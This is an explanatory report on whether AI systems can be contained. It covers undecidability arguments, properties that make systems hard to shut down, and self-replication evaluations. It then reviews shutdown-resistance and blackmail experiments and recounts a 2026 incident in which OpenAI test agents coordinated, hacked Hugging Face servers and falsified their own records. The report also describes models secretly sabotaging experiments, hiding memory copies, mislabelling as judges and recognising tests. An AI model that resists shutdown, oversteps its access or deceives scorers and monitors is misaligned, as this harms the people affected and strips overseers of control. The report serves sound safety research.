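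### Agents that need no release

Few of today's AI agents need to persuade anyone to release them from containment. Companies already connect them to the internet and to customers' files because customers pay for agents with that access.

Suppose a programmer asks why a website is slow. An oracle suggests new code, and the programmer reads it and may notice that it would delete customer records. An agent with access to the site can make that change and hundreds of others while the programmer is asleep, so nobody checks them first or has time to reconsider. The difference is one of degree, however, because an oracle works like a slower agent if the programmer pastes in every suggestion without reading it.

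*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the ways of limiting an AI that Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book. "Boxing" restricts what goes into and out of the AI. "Stunting" means running it on poor hardware or giving it poor data, and "incentives" make it depend on rewards humans control. "Tripwires" shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

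Boxing and stunting make an agent less useful because they limit its access and abilities. Tripwires, such as OpenAI's new monitors, interfere much less with ordinary work. But a tripwire is only as reliable as the test that triggers it, and there is a mathematical argument that no test for harm can be perfect.

### The undecidability proof

The argument starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can correctly determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The program would run forever if the method predicted that it would stop, and stop if the method predicted that it would run forever, so the method would be wrong in both cases.

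Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to show that a perfect test for harm is impossible:

1. Suppose there is a test, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and always reports correctly whether running them would harm humans.
2. Take any program T with an input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
3. T by itself affects nothing outside the computer. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise never does.
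4. Applying the test to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops, whatever T happens to be.
5. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect test can't exist.

For example, T might look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the 18th century that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. A perfect test for harm would have to settle this question to determine whether this HaltHarm is dangerous.

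To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including ones like HaltHarm. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the perfect test, so they conclude that no single procedure can solve the containment problem in every case.

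*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, says that many popular accounts took that paper to mean safe AI is impossible. It traces the core of the paper's argument to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, who in 1953 extended Turing's result to other properties of programs. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can always tell which ones do.

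### What the proof leaves open

CSER mainly objects that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers have to judge particular ones. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but anyone can learn the proof of Pythagoras' theorem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also notes that the halting problem does not prevent a method from giving correct answers for some inputs.

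Specific cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since illustrated. They discuss "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and report that nobody had been able to show whether about 40 machines with five states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a proof that a computer could check, though the general problem remains undecidable.

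Engineers can also restrict what a program can do, which makes it easier to prove how it will behave. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works this way for systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could help with superintelligence, because people want it for problems such as epidemics and climate change, where the input is the whole state of the world. CSER replies that even a system better than humans at every task humans routinely face needn't run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could prevent it from doing so. This reply seems right about the theorem, but it is less reassuring about current models, since agents routinely write and run new programs.

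The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious test, which rejects any program that people can't prove safe. A perfect test has to block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, but a cautious test drops the second requirement. It could reject the HaltHarm program about prime numbers at once, without anyone knowing whether mathematicians are right. Alfonseca and colleagues say that even in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate, but all of those errors could be false alarms. The proof guarantees that a cautious test will reject some safe programs, but it doesn't show that the test will ever accept a dangerous one.

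A cautious test may reject nearly everything, because nobody has a precise definition of harm to humans or a way to prove that a large language model will never cause any. For now, a company that required such proof probably couldn't sell any models.

People can also interrupt a program while it runs, so they don't always need to predict everything it will do. HaltHarm does nothing dangerous until T finishes, so a guard program that blocks the harmful routine as it starts doesn't need to know in advance whether T will finish. Or an operator could limit every run to an hour. Testers would then only need to know what HaltHarm does in that hour, which they could find out by running it in isolation.

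Interruption works for HaltHarm because its harmful routine is clearly labelled. An agent might instead do damage through steps that each look ordinary, such as downloading a file and sending a message, and it may be too late to undo the damage by the time anyone recognises the pattern. Interruption therefore depends on noticing the harm in time, which did not happen at OpenAI in July.

So the proof is a weak reason to expect containment to fail. It rules out a universal test that never errs in either direction, and nobody has such a test for ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They think this confidence might not carry over to a superintelligence that adapts as it learns, but that argument is separate from the theorem. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be very hard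 to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He later wrote an essay listing six properties that make a system hard to shut down, setting aside whether the system would want to resist.

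| Property | How it hinders shutdown | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in power | The system has a large effect before anyone can react | Anticipating the danger, and faster ways to shut down servers |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its growing power or the harm it is heading for | Research into how models work inside, and using explainable systems where the stakes are high |
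| Robustness | Other copies or parts carry on when one stops | Sourbut says this is unclear |
| Dependence | Shutting it down would damage other things people value | Not relying on unproven systems, and planning for their loss |
| Defence | It can use weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection against people who try to stop it | Better security around weapons, and fewer of them |
| Expansion | It copies itself or grows faster than people can remove it | Better computer security, and licensing and monitoring of computing power |

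A system doesn't need all six, and some of them come from ordinary good engineering. Software engineers consider it a serious flaw if one failure can stop a whole service, and they discuss how to keep a service running even if somebody pulls out a power cable. Companies competing for customers also have reasons to make their systems fast and hard to do without. They have much less reason to want a system that hides things from them or spreads on its own, so Sourbut expects those properties to appear mostly through mistakes, malice or the actions of more advanced systems.

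Sourbut expects the first trouble to come from dependence, perhaps as much emotional as economic. People who regard an AI system as a friend or partner may oppose its removal even when it is dangerous. One commenter on the essay imagined that society would come to rely on many separate, limited AI systems until nobody could contemplate unplugging them. A more general AI might then emerge among those systems and inherit their position without needing to escape from anywhere.

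Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the same question in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies don't want to turn off the most powerful AI systems, which run in data centres, because those systems bring in money. They also say that when companies saw AI models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, either because the model was too incompetent to succeed or because the test was too contrived to count.

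They then argue that a system smarter than humans would hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. By the time its operators noticed an attempt to escape, its code might already be running elsewhere, perhaps in a data centre in a rogue state or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

The complaint about companies was stronger before OpenAI paused some of its training this summer, although that pause did not take a major product away from customers. The argument about hidden plans is harder to test, because a system that hid its plans perfectly would look like a safe one. AI systems also seem unlikely to go straight from harmless to undetectable. Weaker systems would probably make clumsy attempts first, which would warn people. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and that companies have a record of explaining such warnings away.

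### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

An AI system would be hardest to switch off if it had spread by copying itself, because people would have to find every copy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models perform the tasks needed for self-copying, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. In its controlled tests, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

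That is a very fast improvement, but a 60% success rate on such tasks doesn't mean a model has a 60% chance of spreading across the internet. Suppose a model has to complete four tasks in a row and has an independent 60% chance at each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it can try each task up to three times, its chance at each rises to 94%, and its chance of completing all four to about 77%.

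Whether a model manages to copy itself depends a lot on whether it gets more than one try. A failed attempt has no consequences in a controlled test, but on the real internet it might alert a security team or cause a cloud provider to close an account. The tests also measure whether a model can copy itself when researchers ask it to, not whether it would try unasked. They are useful mainly as a warning that models may soon no longer be held back by a lack of ability.

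### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei went much further on 12 September, warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year, or between March and September 2027. The Korea Times reported that he wanted the industry to slow down and proposed a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned with the commands and values of responsible people.

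"Take over the internet" could mean getting into a large number of computers, controlling the traffic between them, or preventing people from ever regaining control of them. The first has happened without AI. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a student, disrupted thousands of computers, a substantial share of those then online. People removed it within days.

The worm could spread because it was small enough to run on the machines it reached. The most advanced AI models need specialised chips and a lot of memory, so they can't run on an ordinary phone or home router. A swarm could break into millions of such devices and use them as tools, but the models directing it would have to run in data centres. If the data centres belonged to the company that made the models, the company could switch them off. If the swarm took over someone else's data centre, the owner would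 probably notice expensive machines doing work nobody had ordered. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smaller copies could run in more places, but these would probably be less capable.

The internet's many exchanges, cables and independent operators are another obstacle, because they would hinder a government shutdown. They would also hinder an AI trying to seize the whole network. But many of those operators use the same software, so a single flaw could let the AI into a great many systems at once. Defenders can use AI to find and fix such flaws, but many owners are slow to install the fixes.

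These objections count heavily against a permanent takeover by 2027, but much less against a temporary one, in which a company's agents break into a very large number of machines and cause widespread disruption before anyone stops them. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the July break-in to its own tests.

Amodei's warning usefully includes a date, which most predictions of disaster lack, but it is conditional on what companies do. If they add the safeguards he wants and the internet is still working normally in September 2027, nobody will know whether the safeguards prevented a takeover or the danger was never that great.

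## Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown or harm people

In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, told AI models in the middle of a task that their computer was about to shut down, and some models interfered with the shutdown. Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they could learn that somebody planned to replace them, and some models blackmailed that person. Researchers still disagree about why the models did this.

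### Palisade's shutdown tests

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the fullest version of Palisade's test, reported in a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and had to ask for each new one. Partway through, they were told that their next request would trigger a shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

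The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* also reported that o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times in a set of 100 runs. Thorstad doesn't find such rates surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

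The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

News Ghana reported that Grok 4's resistance rose to 97% when the researchers moved the order to comply into the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally carry more authority than a user's message. This is hard to explain, because resistance should have fallen if the model was simply following the most authoritative instruction.

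Palisade also found more resistance when it told models they would "never run again" after the shutdown, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* (2025). It admitted that it had no robust explanation for the behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade repeated the test in December 2025 with a robot that had permission to shut down, and again saw some resistance.

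### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. In a similar test, described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several sets of instructions.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
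| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

In the top row, Gemini complied immediately with 7% of shutdowns. The researchers counted the other 93% as failures, though the model often just tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, rather than sabotage the shutdown. In the second row, however, some of the failures were attempts to disable the shutdown.

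The researchers also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and both complied in all 500 runs of each. They concluded that the models had resisted because the instructions didn't make clear whether the maths or the shutdown order mattered more. If the models had valued their own survival, the threat to wipe them should have made them resist again.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those three models. But the DeepMind researchers did not test Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown the most, and they warn that resistance might return in a different setting or a larger sample. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

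Palisade replied that clearer wording lowers resistance but often doesn't eliminate it. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's argument that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions". DeepMind's researchers partly agree. In their test, Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than the ones they had written themselves, which they took as a sign that small changes in wording matter a great deal. They also think ambiguous instructions could lead an agent to do real harm, though they would call this an accident and not a sign that the model had its own agenda.

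A commenter on the DeepMind post thought this missed the point. The commenter argued that if a model concludes that staying on would help it finish its task, that is the reasoning that worries people, even if a clear order currently outweighs it. Developers can tell a model not to resist shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful step that might help with a task. One of the DeepMind investigators answered that the models had shown only a narrow version of this reasoning, about one task that a shutdown would interrupt. He saw no evidence that training had given them a general tendency to preserve themselves.

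Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to finish their task, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this behavior even without a survival instinct. Russell's coffee robot, for example, resists being switched off because it could no longer fetch the coffee. The last version of DeepMind's experiment also fits the theory. The models had already finished their task, so shutdown could no longer interfere with it, and they complied every time.

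Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations if nobody intervenes. He objects to the prediction that they will resist even when their actions are leading to a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task in which resistance hurt nobody, and a model whose goals include people's welfare as well as maths might behave differently when lives are at stake. Anthropic had tested a situation closer to that one.

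### Blackmail and the trapped executive

Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in June 2025. They tested 16 models from several developers as assistants inside a simulated company. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

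In some versions, the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. But the threat of replacement alone was sometimes enough to lead to blackmail, and explicit warnings against causing harm did not eliminate it. In another scenario, models could pass confidential files to a competitor.

Anthropic also tested whether a model would let an executive who planned to replace it die. In the scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic emergency alert. News Ghana reported that models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and that DeepSeek R1 did so in 94% of cases. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of how AI agents cover up crimes, quotes the experimenters' description of the scenario as "egregious" and "highly improbable".

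The prompts didn't ask for blackmail or a death, so these results support the machine-action view more directly than the shutdown tests do. But the researchers had left the models very few options. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the researchers acknowledged this in the blackmail study's supplementary materials. The story ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal, put it under strong pressure and encouraged blackmail in other ways. The 96% therefore measures how often Opus 4 chose blackmail when the main alternative was to fail. An assistant in a real company could also complain to another manager or ask for a review of the decision.

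### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and his colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. This excited her trainers, but they had not carefully recorded how often she made meaningless combinations. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, later recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

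Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are making similar mistakes. They say these researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often have no control group, don't specify in advance what would count as scheming, and describe the results as though models had beliefs and desires. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

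They also argue that the cover story can make an ordinary result seem sinister. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and also informed it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would worry about human extinction. Yet people treat the same wavering as evidence of a survival drive when researchers have told the model to finish some problems and also to shut down. The shutdown tests are open to this criticism, but the blackmail study is less so, because nobody instructed the models to threaten anyone.

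The critics' comparison with acting is less convincing. They argue that a model's behaviour in a fictional scenario is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, just as a good actor can play a gangster without being one. This is a fair warning against claims about a model's real character, but an agent that plays a blackmailer in a real office can send a real email, whereas an actor's gun on stage is loaded with blanks.

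Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously. They do not claim that future models are unlikely to scheme.

### What happened when researchers tried again

Blackmail seems to have become much rarer. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the "Agentic Misalignment" test, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail. The company blames the earlier failures mainly on safety training that consisted of ordinary chat and never showed models how to behave when they had tools.

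Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem also show that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or later models. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, which suggests that the model had learned more than the answers to one test.

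Researchers outside Anthropic also found less misconduct. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the scenarios with models from several companies. Every model refused to pass files to a competitor, and in the blackmail scenario the models refused or hedged. But the scenarios had been public for a year, so developers could have trained against them, and the paper calls for harder, less familiar tests.

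Models behaved worse in some of the new tests. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to keep the other model running. The researchers reported that models deceived people and disabled the shutdown without being told to. Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, so that score didn't guarantee good behaviour in a different shutdown test. The theory also doesn't easily explain this result, because saving another model doesn't obviously help a model finish its own work.

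Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for failures in 14 newer models. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on another model, and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of them, and in some cases reported afterwards that everything had gone to plan. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models in this scenario never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many of them blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

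In a single run of another scenario, an operator was shutting down a Gemini-based agent with instructions to comply gracefully. The agent instead backed up its memory in public. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it did so but secretly kept another copy.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank models. They adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, and made more adjustments with some models than with others. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave about 16% of the time.

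One of their experiments answers several of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints. The researchers asked models to act as judges and label whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, for example to avoid helping with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only what they told the judge about how the label would be used, and called each model 90 times per condition.

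Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the correct label would supposedly train future models to stop refusing, but in only 16.7% when the wrong label would supposedly do so. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The researchers also let some judges decline to label the case. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%.

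Unlike the blackmail scenario, the experiment had a comparison condition and a harmless alternative. It shows that the expected consequences of a label influenced what the judges wrote. Stricter labelling rules greatly reduced the problem, to 6.7% for Mythos Preview, so instructions matter here too. The models seemed to be protecting behaviour they treated as ethical, rather than themselves. Even so, a company that uses AI to monitor other AI needs accurate labels, whatever the judge thinks of them.

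### Whether models recognise a test

A model might behave well in a test because its training worked or because it has recognized the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to investigate this. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers, or ask it to distinguish tests from real use. Some suspicion among models may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give them the high-stakes jobs in these scenarios.

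Anthropic's perfect scores have this problem. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Anthropic withheld the full results for the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often said that it was in a test. The company suspected that Haiku 4.5 recognised the test even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real emergencies. Anthropic later claimed that models had stopped blackmailing people, starting with Haiku 4.5.

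Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent its awareness of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So recognising the test explains some of the good behaviour. It probably doesn't explain most of the improvement over Opus 4, whose rate was 96%, although the suppression may have been incomplete.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In DeepMind's shutdown test, Gemini sometimes raised the possibility that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite the shutdown message. It did so in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. When it was warned in advance, it failed less often, but raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. Some of the alarming shutdown results from 2025 may therefore have come from models that treated the test as a game. Models may also have picked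 up on what the examiners wanted in some of the later blackmail tests that produced reassuring results.

Companies and researchers can't easily correct for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports test recognition in both open and proprietary models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned the test so often. In the newer simulations by Lynch and colleagues, however, most models rarely mentioned a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, but no other company's model did so in more than two. Either the scenarios had become more convincing or the models suspected a test without mentioning it.

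In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI models' ability to recognise monitoring with their tendency to act against it. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 29 sets of tasks scored from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.71 for recognising their situation, but 0.21 for sabotaging controls and 0.18 for deliberately underperforming on tests. Sonnet 4.5 recognised monitoring well and seldom acted against it, while Gemini 3 Pro acted against it much more. Scores for self-preservation also varied a lot between models.

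They then multiplied three scores for each model:

**Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × ability to do harm × ability to evade monitoring**

Because the three scores are multiplied, a model must do well on all of them to get a high result. A model that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125, and a zero on any one makes the result zero. The actual results ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable a loss of control.

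The scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A failure meant that the model completed a harmful task and an AI monitor missed it. But in the paper's examples, the instructions strongly encourage the harm. One system prompt includes an instruction to keep a hidden copy of some malicious software. The failure rates therefore partly measure obedience to bad instructions, and the correlation is little evidence of what a model would do when nobody wanted the harm.

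### What each view can infer

People who hold the human-threat view can fairly say that the instructions humans write for a model had a large effect. The same Gemini model complied at once in 7% of runs with one prompt and in all runs with another. They can also point to a scenario by Lynch and colleagues in which a company founder asks a model to help him hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 19. In those runs a person wanted the harm and the model was at fault for helping him, although Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never altered the records.

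The best evidence for the machine-action view comes from the cases in which nobody asked for the harmful step, such as the blackmail, the secret sabotage and the false labels. They show that a model can choose such a step while pursuing a harmless or even admirable aim, and it need not want to live to do so. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who points out that a rabbit running from a fox has a body that must constantly rebuild itself to stay alive, whereas a model that alters a shutdown script has nothing comparable to maintain.

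Neither side can use the rates to predict how often an agent will misbehave in real work, because researchers wrote many of the scenarios to produce misbehaviour and the models often had reason to suspect this. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model could defeat a determined attempt to switch it off. In Palisade's test, the model only had to get past a shutdown script on the computer it was using, and nobody was standing by to switch it off if the script failed.

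## The 2026 incidents and whom they implicate

The shutdown and blackmail experiments could not hurt anyone outside the laboratory. The incidents of 2026 also began as tests, but the agents got into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents carried out the largest of these attacks, on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

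### A hacking test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a specified flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves success by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet access.

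The test's developers unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw can't be used for an attack. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It rarely gave up on a task, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to try something they weren't allowed to do.

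Similar behaviour had appeared in training. On 8 May an agent without internet access tried and failed to get online to fetch linked files it needed for a spreadsheet. Four days later an agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing, and other agents found such notes and began to write their own.

Training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking restrictions. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it, and the training process scored this as a success. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their computing environment increasingly often during one training run.

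### The attack of 11 to 13 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in test runs that began on 7 July. One of them started a message board on the evening of 8 July. Another found it and wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had learned how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent became a coordinator and assigned hundreds of jobs. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might teach the rest something. These volunteers often had little to lose, because they were nearly out of working time or believed they had already spoiled their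 score.

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one of them got a Hugging Face server to release private data. After another agent repeated this, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator access across several clusters of computers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

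About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, because many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. Their account better explains why the agents kept going after they could produce the flags. It also makes the attack look pointless, because OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared, and an agent that handed in its flag would apparently have passed.

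There is better evidence that some agents recognised they were doing something wrong. Wijk and colleagues found agents reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joining anyway to help their "peers". At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not even have considered the work cheating, which no longer seems right given these findings. The article also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that still seems right.

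Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The investigators admit that more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

Their inquiry had other limits. The investigators could not question the research model, and they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because they had over a thousand very long transcripts to read. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

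### Which steps of switching off failed

The dates show how OpenAI did at each of the four steps in switching off a system.

| Step | What happened | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit its reach | Agents reached the internet by 26 May and again from 8 July | No |
| Notice a problem | Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July. The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended | Only in part |
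| Decide to act | Staff let a test continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July. They stopped the tests after the alert of 19 July | Not until after the attack |
| Stop every copy | OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July | Yes, with a delay |

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. So people at OpenAI knew two weeks before the attack that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

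OpenAI did not end the attack either. Many of the agents' runs finished together early on 12 July, and investigators could not discover why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

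On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised them. OpenAI told the public the next day.

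OpenAI therefore found out about its part nine days after the attack began, and only because its agents then did something else suspicious. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

The final step went fairly well, but the conditions were favourable. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so no customers lost a service when it went offline. Even so, one version remained for six days after OpenAI reported the family shut down. Switching agents off also doesn't remove what they have left behind. On 19 July a different model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

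### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

On the human-threat view, OpenAI created nearly all the conditions for the attack. It asked agents to hack, removed the filters, set impossible tasks and trained a model not to give up. Its training rewarded some of the agents' earlier rule-breaking, and its staff let a test continue after an alert.

OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. When it gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they suggest ordinary precautions could have prevented most of the harm.

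On the machine-action view, those conditions explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why they attacked it, since the same carelessness by OpenAI with a word processor would not have harmed the company. Nobody told the agents to contact one another, falsify records or enter another company's servers, and many recognised that the attack was not permitted.

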